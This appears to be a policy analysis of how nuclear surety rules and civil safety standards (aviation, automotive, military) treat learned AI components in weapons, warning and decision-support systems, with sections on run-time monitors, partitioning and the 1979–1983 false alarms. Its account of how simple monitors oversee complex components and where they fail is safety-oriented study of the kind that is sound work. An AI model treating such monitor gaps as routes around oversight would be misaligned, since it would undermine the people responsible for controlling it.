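The Air Force has been rewriting the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 weapons safety experts from the Air Force, its government partners and industry met for a three-day session. The aims included keeping up with emerging technology and giving acquisition programmes more flexibility, but Segura does not mention AI. A U.S. Air Force photo caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), dates the session to June 2025 and the expected publication to later that year. The 2022 text was still online in July 2026.

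The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), a policy directive dated 8 January, does not mention AI either. The Air Force's main public rules on nuclear surety and software therefore contain no AI-specific test. The Navy's rules may differ, since neither Air Force manual covers its submarines.

Warhead software that the Energy Department produces and qualifies for its own equipment does not normally need Air Force design certification. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) calls for assessments of whether anyone has subverted or corrupted weapon systems, components or codes. Those assessments would cover a model that an adversary had tampered with, but they would not help evaluate an untampered model that behaves unexpectedly.

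ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) reported that NNSA, the department's warhead agency, unveiled an "AI-enabled" test vehicle in June. The phrase could mean that AI helped design the vehicle or that it carries a learned component in flight. Only a learned component on board would raise the questions in this section.

Broader policy does not fill the gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, but that directive is not a nuclear certification rule. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires a security and governance policy for all of the Pentagon's AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, but this requirement is also general.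 A bill drafted in the U.S. Senate (2026) would class any Pentagon use of AI relating to nuclear command and control as "high-consequence", but that label is not a prohibition.

### Whether to add an explicit ban

The proposals that do contain a prohibition cover decisions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon. A learned filter on a prearming circuit makes no such decision, so the bill probably wouldn't apply to it. Banning learned components from critical paths would require a separate rule.

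One reason to write an explicit ban is that the present barrier is weak. For frozen networks, it depends on the word "should", the safety branch's judgement and verifiers' inability to prove a negative. The branch could waive the clause on intelligible code for a useful component without deciding, as a matter of policy, to admit machine learning. The rewrite could have the same effect if greater flexibility meant looser rules on auto-generated code. Under an explicit ban, admitting machine learning would require an open policy decision. The ban would also be simpler to apply, since a reviewer would only need to ask whether the component's behaviour depends on parameters fitted to data.

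The United States could adopt such a ban alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, favours self-imposed limits, partly because an international agreement on AI would be hard to verify.

The main argument for relying on general criteria is that a ban on machine learning needs a definition, and every simple definition fails somewhere. "Artificial intelligence" can include rule-based programs that a reviewer can read line by line. "Neural network" leaves out other learned methods that can be just as opaque. "Parameters fitted to data" would cover an ordinary pressure sensor, which an engineer calibrates by fitting a straight line to measurements and storing two numbers. The drafters of a ban would also have to decide whether it covered C code written by an AI tool, which has no fitted parameters and can be audited like any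 other program. General criteria avoid these disputes because they test for the properties that matter, and they also rule out hand-written software that nobody can follow.

Supporters of general criteria can also argue that AI may improve surety, as the 2025 article recognises. This is a weaker argument against a ban confined to critical paths, because most of the promising uses, such as searching designs for signs of sabotage or predicting which parts will fail, work just as well outside those paths.

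The manual's rule on wear-levelling offers a way around the definition problem. Wear-levelling moves data around a flash memory chip so that no part wears out early, which makes it hard to verify where anything is stored. The manual bars it for data that can affect the software handling Critical Signals, unless the developer tests every possible combination of addresses. A rule for learned components could likewise bar fitted parameters from any component that initiates, impacts or validates a Critical Signal, unless the verifiers had checked the component's output for every possible input, by testing or by mathematical proof.

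The sensor's straight line would pass easily. A tiny network with two 8-bit inputs might also pass, since there are only 65,536 input combinations to test. With 100 such inputs, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, so the developer would need a proof that covered them all.

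## Assigning criticality levels and partitioning software

A strict ban on learned components in critical paths would still leave them elsewhere in a weapon system, in its displays, maintenance tools and data links. Engineers would have to decide how carefully to build each one and how to keep faults in lightly checked programs from affecting strictly checked ones. Aircraft and car makers have worked on both problems for decades because they also run software with different levels of trust on the same machines. They assign each component a criticality level based on the harm its failure could cause, and they use partitioning, which separates programs in memory and processing time so that one cannot disturb another.

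### Five levels in aviation

Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a standard the American body RTCA published in 2011. Safety engineers assign the software a level from A to E based on the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft. Aviation regulators also set a probability target for that effect.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the system, per flight hour | Code coverage that tests must reach |
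|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope | Below 1 in 10 million | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload | Below 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
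| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins | Below 1 in 1,000, for reference only | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None | None |

The targets apply to whole systems, including their hardware. DO-178C does not assign software its own failure rate, and testing could hardly show that software met one. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, by the same calculation as for the Air Force's limits on accidental activation.

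The criticality level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Level A has 71 objectives, such as showing that each piece of code traces back to a requirement, and someone independent must confirm 30 of them. Level C has 62 objectives, but only five need independent confirmation. Level D has 26 objectives, and level E has none.

Moving a neural network from level C to level A would not make the coverage figures much more informative. The layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs contains one real decision, which replaces negative totals with zero. A single run that produces some positive outputs and some zeros therefore satisfies even the level A coverage rule, whatever the weights are.

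Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, so designers use independent components for the most dangerous functions. ARP4754B, the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, lets them divide the rigour between these components. If two components would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the designer can build one to level A and the other no lower than level C, or both to level B.

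### Misleading cockpit displays

A pilot who trusts a false horizon on a cockpit display can fly into the ground, even though the display does not control the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on electronic displays, AC 25-11B (2014), therefore treats misleading information as a hazard in its own right. Information is misleading if it is wrong but credible enough that the crew does not notice the error. The guidance gives example objectives for displays of attitude (how far the aircraft is pitched or banked).

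| Failure | Objective | Approximate probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots lose their primary attitude displays | Remote to extremely remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| One primary display is misleading | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Both primary displays are misleading | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |
| The crew loses every attitude display, including the standby | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

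The target for two misleading displays is 100 to 10,000 times stricter than the target for two blank ones. Pilots know to use the standby instrument when both screens go blank, but they may have no reason to look at it when both screens show the same false horizon. Designers can meet the stricter target by comparing independent sensors and flagging any disagreement, because a flagged error no longer counts as misleading.

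Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 also sets display rules for aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. Weapon status must appear on a dedicated display or in a fixed area of a larger one. A label may appear beside a button only if the button can start a function. An alert about an abnormal condition must remain until a person acknowledges it. These rules reduce confusion over the controls, but they do not grade credible false readings by the harm they could do. A reviewer could adopt that grading from aviation without changing the manual.

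### Partitioning in space and time

ARINC 653 is an aviation standard for operating systems that keep programs apart on a shared processor. Each program runs in its own partition. Partitioning in space means the hardware checks every memory read and write and blocks any outside the partition's own area. Partitioning in time gives each partition fixed slots in a repeating schedule.

Suppose a processor repeats a 100-millisecond schedule, with 30 milliseconds for the prearming software, 50 for a learned fault predictor and 20 for a display. If the predictor gets stuck in an endless loop, the operating system stops it after 50 milliseconds and starts the display. The prearming software still gets its 30 milliseconds in the next cycle. The predictor and the prearming software can exchange data only through channels that the system's integrator set up in advance.

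Under Manual 91-119, a real-time operating system (one that guarantees a response within a set time) must conform to ARINC 653 "or equivalent spatial partitioning". The alternative does not mention time partitioning. The manual's section on operating systems applies only where a software failure could stop the system from cancelling a Critical Signal or sending a Safing Command. In those cases, a developer who chose an equivalent without time partitioning would still have to satisfy the manual's separate rules on scheduling and deadlines.

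Every partition depends on the operating system that enforces it, so the manual also sets conditions for the operating system. It must have been on sale for at least five years. Its maker must have changed the core of the scheduler less than twice a year on average, and must have fixed defects and added functions at least once a year. These conditions favour a product that is stable but still maintained. Meeting them is only indirect evidence of quality, but the manual lets developers use such an operating system without analysing its source code.

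A multi-core processor has several processing units, or cores, on one chip. The Department of the Air Force manual warns that these cores generally share memory and cache, the small store of fast memory that holds recently used data. Developers sometimes mistakenly treat programs on different cores as separate, but the cores need additional partitioning in both space and time. The manual's simplest recommendation is to put the programs on different single-core processors.

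Learned components can make this problem worse. A network with 10 million parameters of four bytes each takes up 40 megabytes, which is larger than the cache on many embedded processors. Each time the network runs, it may pull most of those parameters through the shared memory and push out data that another core needs. The prearming software could then take 35 milliseconds for a task that normally takes 25 and miss its 30-millisecond slot, even though the network never accessed that software's memory. Civil regulators call this kind of path an interference channel, and in their guidance on multi-core processors (AC 20-193 in the United States) they expect developers to find and deal with these channels.

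Partitioning stops one program from corrupting another, but it does not check whether the messages a program is allowed to send are true. Better engineering cannot remove this limit. If the fault predictor reports a broken safing circuit as sound over a permitted channel to a maintenance display, the partitions will not stop the false report, even when they all work correctly.

### Unrated functions and rated monitors in cars

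The car industry's standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D. Unlike aviation, it puts the strictest level last. Below level A is a class called QM, for quality management, where ordinary good engineering is enough. Engineers rate each hazard by three scores:

- severity (S), from 1 to 3;
- exposure (E), from 1 to 4, for how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters;
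- controllability (C), from 1 to 3, where 3 means that fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could usually avoid the harm.

For these scores, the standard's table amounts to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM. Steering that locks at speed would score 3 + 4 + 3 and get level D.

The controllability score accounts for a human's ability to step in, and lowering it from 3 to 2 lowers the rating by one level. The designer has to support the lower score with evidence about what drivers do. A claim that an officer would catch a model's mistake also lowers the apparent danger of the software, so it should meet at least the same standard of evidence.

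ISO 26262 allows software with different ratings to share a computer if the designer can show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one element cannot cause another to violate a safety requirement. The designer has to consider memory, timing and the exchange of information, including lost, delayed, repeated and corrupted messages. Like ARINC 653, freedom from interference offers little protection against a message that arrives intact but is wrong.

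The standard also allows decomposition, which splits a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. Designers can meet a level D requirement with two level B elements, with one element at level C and one at level A, or with a QM function beside a level D monitor. The last option is the most tempting for machine learning because the learned function then needs no safety rating.

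Suppose a learned cruise control decides how hard a car accelerates. The safety requirement is that the car must not accelerate at more than 1.5 metres per second squared unless the driver presses the pedal. A small level D monitor reads the pedal and the measured acceleration, and cuts the motor's power when the car exceeds the limit. The monitor enforces the limit without relying on the cruise control, as the standard requires, so the cruise control can be QM.

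The arrangement fails for a requirement to brake whenever a pedestrian steps into the road. A monitor that reads only the pedal and the acceleration cannot detect a pedestrian. To meet this requirement on its own, it would need a camera and software to recognise people, which would make it about as complex as the function it is meant to check. Decomposition helps with learned components only where checking the output is much easier than producing it.

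For a catastrophic failure, aviation's ARP4754B would not let the second component fall below level C, while the automotive standard ISO 26262 allows one with no safety rating. A nuclear reviewer has good reason to prefer aviation's minimum, because the unrated car function relies entirely on the monitor's independence, and reviewers can easily miss a shared power supply, clock or sensor that would undermine it.

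### Software that only informs an operator

The Pentagon's general standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, grades software by how much control it has and the harm it could contribute to. Together, these give a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5. The matrix for a catastrophic mishap is shown below.

| Control category | What the software does | Index for a catastrophic mishap |
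|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information that requires an immediate set response from the operator | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or gives information for critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
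| 4. Influential | Gives safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, where avoiding the mishap does not require the operator to act | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor gives safety-significant information | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the code or the detailed design. Software at index 5 needs no safety work once engineers have confirmed its classification.

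A system that only informs people therefore still gets an index of 3 if it could contribute to a catastrophe, even if its developer calls it advisory. Manual 91-119 may give the same software no grade, because its trace starts only at the human action. The manual's references include ARINC 653 but neither *MIL-STD-882E* nor DO-178C. A programme may have to apply *MIL-STD-882E* for other reasons, but its safety team should check this rather than assume that the nuclear manual covers advisory software.

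The index depends heavily on the boundary between categories. Suppose a learned model warns the crew of an aircraft that a weapon's environment has become dangerous. If the crew has time to weigh the warning against other evidence, the model is influential and has index 3. If only an immediate response to the warning can prevent an accident, the model is semi-autonomous and has index 1. The code might be identical in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know how much time the operator has and what else the operator can see. Neither appears in the software's documents.

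Aviation and the Pentagon also differ on software that informs people's decisions. Aviation applies its strictest objective to software that could mislead both pilots about the aircraft's attitude. The military matrix lowers the criticality of influential software by two steps because a person stands between the information and the harm. That reduction is reasonable only if the person has an independent way to notice the error. The aviation approach seems safer where everyone involved would see the same output.

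Neither scale was designed for nuclear war. The military standard's catastrophic category begins at a single death, so an accident that kills one technician and a mistaken nuclear attack fall in the same category, and the strictest grade available for either is Index 1.

### Letting a simple monitor overrule a complex component

Run-time assurance extends the idea of the car's monitor to systems that operate in changing situations. A complex component, which may be learned, proposes an action, and a simple monitor predicts whether the system could recover afterwards. If so, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, but they can leave the complex component largely unverified.

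Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v. The backup controller brakes at a rate a after a delay t, so it needs a distance of

vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The monitor must hand control to the brakes before the gap falls to 50 metres, whatever the learned driving software proposes. An engineer can prove this without knowing anything about the software's parameters, although the proof assumes that the brakes work and that the car has measured the gap correctly.

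The US Air Force has used a related design on the F-16 since 2014, although the complex component being supervised is usually a human pilot. A collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash into the ground is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Manual 91-119 describes a simpler, related method, a "keep alive" device that acts when a regular message stops. The Department of the Air Force suggests it for prearming consent and authorisation, partly because the device can be small enough to verify easily. The manual also requires every nuclear critical processor to have a hardware watchdog timer, which detects when a program has stopped responding. Because both mechanisms detect a missing signal or response, a learned component that kept sending its regular message while producing nonsense would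 not trigger either of them.

A stronger monitor would check for human intent, which it could do by passing a prearming signal only while a physical consent switch was closed. It would work equally well whether the equipment behind it was a relay or a large neural network. There is no comparably simple way to check whether a pattern of radar tracks is a real attack, so the monitor protects the transmission of an order much better than it protects the information behind the order.

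Civil nuclear regulators are considering similar designs. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, lists automated monitors as one way to deal with AI failures. It also recommends studying the whole system around an AI component before the component itself. For models that keep learning in service, Adelard would require a demonstration that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which it thinks is probably infeasible in most cases.

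### Civil standards for machine learning in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for certifying learned components. The main draft is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which a joint committee has been preparing since 2019. The committee is writing it to address a problem similar to the one with manual 91-119. Existing standards expect people to design the software and trace its code to requirements, but a machine produces the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to the aircraft's requirements.

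The draft treats the model and the data processing it needs to run as a single unit for assurance. It sets requirements for performance and data quality as well as for the development process. As SAE International and EUROCAE described it in August 2025, the first issue covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. It also does not cover human factors or information security.

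The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on human factors and security are due the same day, and one on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is due in June 2027.

The cap at level C supports keeping learned components out of nuclear critical functions. Airliners fly millions of hours a year and their makers learn from every reported fault, yet the committee is not ready to set rules for learned software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Nobody has comparable experience with nuclear orders. However, the committee presents the cap as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology and has not found that higher levels are impossible. A later issue will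 cover more techniques, so an argument that rests only on the cap could become outdated.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in parallel. It classifies AI by its relationship with the user, from level 0, where a system automates information with no link to decisions, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. These levels do not measure how bad a failure would be, so they cannot replace a criticality level. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It would waive formal qualification of an AI tool if someone fully and independently verified its outputs, but would require it if people relied on unchecked outputs for safety-related work.

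EASA proposed its first general AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt these rules to particular areas of aviation. In June the agency also opened consultation on a new edition of its guidance, which now also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. These are steps towards binding rules, but a designer cannot yet certify a product against them.

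Standards for cars are slightly further along. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and adds guidance on training data and on arguing that a learned component is safe enough. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it is provisional, and ISO must review it within three years and either extend it, convert it into a full standard or withdraw it.

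The European Union's AI Act adds little here. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that duties for AI used as a safety component in regulated products will apply from August 2028, and that the Act leaves civil aviation and motor vehicles mostly to their own legislation. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### When doing nothing is also a failure

Many of these methods rely on having a safe state to fall back on. The monitor in the braking example is simple because stopping a car is nearly always acceptable. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so aviation sets separate targets for the loss of a display and for a display that misleads the pilots. A nuclear force is closer to the aircraft, because the always/never rule forbids failing to act on a genuine order as well as acting on a false one.

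An example with redundant channels illustrates the conflict. Suppose one channel has a 1 in 1,000 probability, p, of acting when it should not, and the same probability, q, of failing to act when it should.

| Arrangement | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | p² = 1 in a million | About 2q = 2 in 1,000 |
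| Two channels, either can act | About 2p = 2 in 1,000 | q² = 1 in a million |
| Three channels, any two must agree | About 3p² = 3 in a million | About 3q² = 3 in a million |

With two channels, designers can lower one failure probability only by raising the other. Three channels with a vote lower both, but only if the channels fail independently. If a tenth of the failures affect all three channels at once, both probabilities rise to about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the values in the table. Three models trained on the same data could easily share that many mistakes, because any gap in the data affects all three.

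The Department of the Air Force resolves the conflict by generally treating inaction as a reliability issue, not a safety issue. Manual 91-119 also claims that none of its requirements will reduce the weapon system's reliability. That seems unlikely to be true of every safeguard it describes, because a device that deactivates all critical functions when a message stops can also do so when the message fails during a genuine order.

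This priority has a reasonable defence. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea partly to be able to respond after a first attack, so it can still retaliate if a land-based missile fails to launch, but it cannot take back a mistaken launch. On this view, designers should accept many failures to act to prevent one false action, and civil monitors that default to a safe state transfer fairly well to the weapon itself.

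The defence is weaker for the communications network, where losing a message can cause either kind of failure. Suppose a learned router sends messages to bombers that have already taken off. If it loses an order to attack, the bombers fail to respond, and if it loses an order to turn back, they could carry out an attack that the President has cancelled, unless their procedures require a further positive order before they attack. No default is safe for both messages. An engineer has to grade the router by the worst consequence of any message it may carry, and set separate targets for lost and false messages.

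## Deciding whether early warning and decision support are surety-critical

A president who orders a nuclear attack because of a false warning does not break any of the four surety standards, because the order is authorised. Historians sometimes call a war that begins this way inadvertent, but in the standards the word applies to acts such as arming and launching, and in this case the crews would carry out those acts on purpose.

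The danger is greatest for a country that might launch on warning, firing its missiles when sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the aim is to use the missiles before the attack destroys them, but a mistaken report could start a nuclear war. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, describes launch on warning as American policy and says the time to decide could be less than 20 minutes. Officially, launch on warning is an option for the President, not a commitment.

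### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Two official reports are the main public record of the American alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote one for the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 1980. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published the other, *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?*, in May 1981.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles) and in the Pentagon's command centre showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary alert, and about ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the President aboard. The alarm lasted about six minutes. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found that none was reporting an attack. Simulated attack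 data had got into the live warning computers. The data came from a test, according to the official reports, or from a training tape, according to Lin. NORAD later built a separate facility for such tests.

On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a device that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts, causing a false warning of a missile attack. The Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The warnings disappeared, but new ones then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens soon showed submarine-launched missiles again. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failed chip changed some of the zeros to twos,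 and no check along the way caught the change. The same thing happened three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began at the sensor. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new infrared satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the reports as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars never confirmed the attack. The usual explanation is that a satellite misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket plumes. This account relies mostly on what Petrov and his former commander said years later, so it is less certain than the American record.

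None of these systems used machine learning, so a ban on learned components would not have prevented any of the alarms. Lin argues that AI could have made the 1979 alarm worse. In his view, an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the alarm for a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies everything the sensors would show during an attack.

Whether an AI system would have caught the 1979 false alarm depends on where it got its data. The satellites and radars showed no attack, so a model connected directly to them would not have reported one, but a model that read the contaminated computer probably would have. Petrov's case supports Lin's wider point better, because Petrov's belief that nobody attacks with just five missiles was a judgement about war that can't be read from a sensor. The same belief would have misled him if the attack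 had been real and small.

### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology requires the confirming sensor to work on a different physical principle from the one that raised the alarm. Satellites detect a rocket's heat, while radars detect echoes of the radio waves they send out. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can trigger a false alarm from a satellite, but a radar would detect no missile. Radar can also give false alarms, as in October 1960, when echoes from the rising Moon led a new American radar in Greenland to report a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed it, because the Moon does not give off heat like a rocket's.

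A satellite can report a launch within about a minute, but a radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, which can take ten minutes or more if the missile comes from another continent. A president who waits for radar to confirm the satellite's report has that much less time to decide.

Dual phenomenology also protects only against faults in the sensors. In 1979 and 1980 the faults were in equipment downstream of the sensors, so having two kinds of sensor didn't help. Those alarms ended because officers could bypass the faulty equipment and contact the sensor sites or another command post. If a single program merges the satellite and radar data and officers see only the merged picture, they lose that check, however independent the sensors are.

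A simple calculation shows how often a very accurate system would still be wrong. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches, missile tests and large fires, and correctly recognises 99.9 per cent of them as harmless. This percentage is its specificity. The expected number of false alarms is

1,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1 a year

A volume of 1,000 events is plausible. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about missile warning data in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2,500 a year. If a real attack came once a century and the system always detected it, the system would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one.

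A second sensor with the same specificity, whose errors were independent of the first's, would wrongly confirm one in 1,000 of these false alarms. Both sensors would then indicate a false attack about once in 1,000 years. If one learned model interprets the data from both sensors, its mistakes can affect both, and the true rate could be much higher.

For a false alarm to lead to a launch, officers also have to miss the error, the conferences have to present the attack as real, and the President has to choose to fire before anyone discovers the mistake. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended without a presidential decision. There is no public estimate of how likely these remaining steps are, so nobody can convert a rate of one false alarm a year into a probability of war. The false alarm rate is still useful for comparing two versions of the warning software, as long as the reviewer also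 compares how many real launches each would miss.

### Classing warning as critical

One way to address the gap in the standards is to class early warning as surety-critical. In a launch on warning, the President and the officers know about the attack only through the warning system, so an error there can do as much harm as a false launch command. Higgins comes close to this position when he calls early warning and detection "safety-critical". He also notes that there is hardly any real data from nuclear conflict on which to train or test a model.

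Higgins would still allow AI in early warning, provided that people can always check its conclusions against independent sources and the system keeps working if the AI fails. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. Classifying early warning as surety-critical therefore does not have to mean banning AI from it. The classification could amount to a ban in practice if it required the Air Force's strictest grade of verification, because nobody can show that a large network does what it should "and nothing else".

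The main drawback of classifying these systems as surety-critical is slower upgrades. If every significant change to Pathfinder, NORAD's learned system for combining sensor data, required nine months of independent verification, operators would spend those months using software that didn't account for a new radar or a missile an adversary had just tested. Old equipment also has risks. The General Accounting Office reported in 1981 that NORAD's computers were out of date after a long and badly managed effort to replace them.

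Detection could also get worse. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software reports an attack, but the software will then miss more real launches. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) lists both errors as risks of AI in nuclear decisions. If reviewers approve or reject software mainly on its false alarms, its developers will have a reason to accept more misses.

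How much a missed launch matters depends on the country's forces. A country that relies on missiles in silos could lose them before it knew of the attack, while one that relies on submarines at sea could still retaliate. Lin makes the related argument that nobody can judge AI in command and control separately from the nuclear posture it serves. Removing silo-based missiles, for example, would reduce the danger of a false alarm without changing the software, because the country would no longer need to launch them on warning.

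A broader definition of "critical" also has no obvious limit. Saltini points out that systems outside NC3 can affect nuclear decisions. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy also uses those satellites for its nuclear forces, it could see the attack as the start of something worse. The AI system adds to nuclear risk even though it has no part in nuclear command and control. If "critical" covered everything that could mislead a president on either side, it would include much of the armed forces and the intelligence services.

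### Keeping warning outside the class

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and on AI at the White House, would draw the line much later. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He expects AI to bring large benefits to early warning and detection, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he says must stay with the President. His line would leave early warning outside the surety-critical class, though he is discussing where AI may be used, not how surety rules should classify it.

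This is easy to apply. A reviewer can trace a prearming signal from a switch to a weapon but has no comparable path to follow through everything a president might hear during a crisis. Warning software could also improve as fast as the armed forces' other software. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council who took part in the same interview, thinks faster detection could give a president more time to choose between attacking and waiting. Higgins hopes for the same benefit but fears that governments will use the time saved to respond faster.

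Vaddi also says that the false alarms and accidents of the Cold War are much harder to repeat today, though not impossible. Most of his evidence concerns the weapons, such as less sensitive explosives and missiles that no longer use liquid fuel. These changes make an accidental explosion less likely but have no effect on a false warning.

If early warning is not classed as surety-critical, a human decision can become meaningless without any rule being broken. Lin describes a chain in which AI handles every step from satellite and radar data to a high-confidence recommendation, and the national leader is the first person involved. The leader still decides, so there is a human in the loop, but the leader has only the information the AI supplied. McGuire's line would not require a surety reviewer to examine such a chain.

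Other officials might. The main infrared warning satellites have their own certification for nuclear command and control, and the classified directives could require strict tests of the software behind them. Such tests would answer much of the objection, but outsiders cannot tell whether the directives require them.

### Grading by dependence

Most recent policy writing favours grading each use of AI by its risk. Saltini would consider the model's characteristics and limitations, its place in the system, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for stricter oversight of uses where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. It includes early warning and decision support among these uses, and ranks them well above using AI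 to model the ageing of warheads.

Lin offers six conditions that make a use less risky. Here they are applied to two possible uses of AI at a warning radar.

| Condition that lowers the risk | Predicting which radar parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | No close equivalent |
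| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | Yes, by inspecting the part | Perhaps not before a decision is due |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Yes, crews can return to a fixed maintenance schedule | Only if operators keep their access to the separate sensors |
| Something can limit the worst result of a failure | Spare parts and other radars | Independent warning before a launch, but nothing can disable a land-based missile afterwards |

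Lin says that these conditions have no common scale, and that a use is probably more sensible the more of them it meets. Counting them could mislead, though. A tool for recommending nuclear options might resemble commercial planning software and be easy to switch off, but meeting those two conditions would not make up for a president having three minutes to review its advice.

A better grade would directly measure how much the decision depends on the component. To assign it, the reviewer would assume that the component gives a wrong but believable output, then list what each person in the chain would see that contradicted it, and how soon. When the chip failed in 1980, officers could see within minutes that NORAD's information did not match their own. An officer with only a merged picture might see nothing wrong until the radars failed to find the missiles, and even then only if someone showed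 him the radar data separately.

Decision support is harder to grade this way because some of its errors make no false claim that anyone could contradict. Vaddi suggests that AI could tell a president which targets have already been destroyed or no longer matter to the political aim. If the software wrongly removes the least destructive option, the president sees a shorter list and has no reason to suspect an omission. The only protection is for planners to prepare options separately and compare the lists, which takes some of the time the software was supposed to save.

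Grading has drawbacks too. It requires evidence about what people do under pressure, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under stress. A system's grade can also change even if its software stays the same. If the Air Force retired an older radar display, the officers would depend more on the merged picture, and its grade ought to rise. A programme office that wanted to avoid the strictest checks would also have an incentive to overstate the alternatives available to operators.

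Despite these problems, grading with a fixed minimum fits the history best. A component should count as surety-critical if it could present a convincing false attack, or a dangerously incomplete set of options, to the President's conferences with nothing independent to expose the error. Other warning software could then meet lighter requirements and change more quickly. The rule should apply to ordinary equipment as well as AI, since the device that caused the 1980 alarms would have counted as surety-critical if the command posts had been unable to compare their information.

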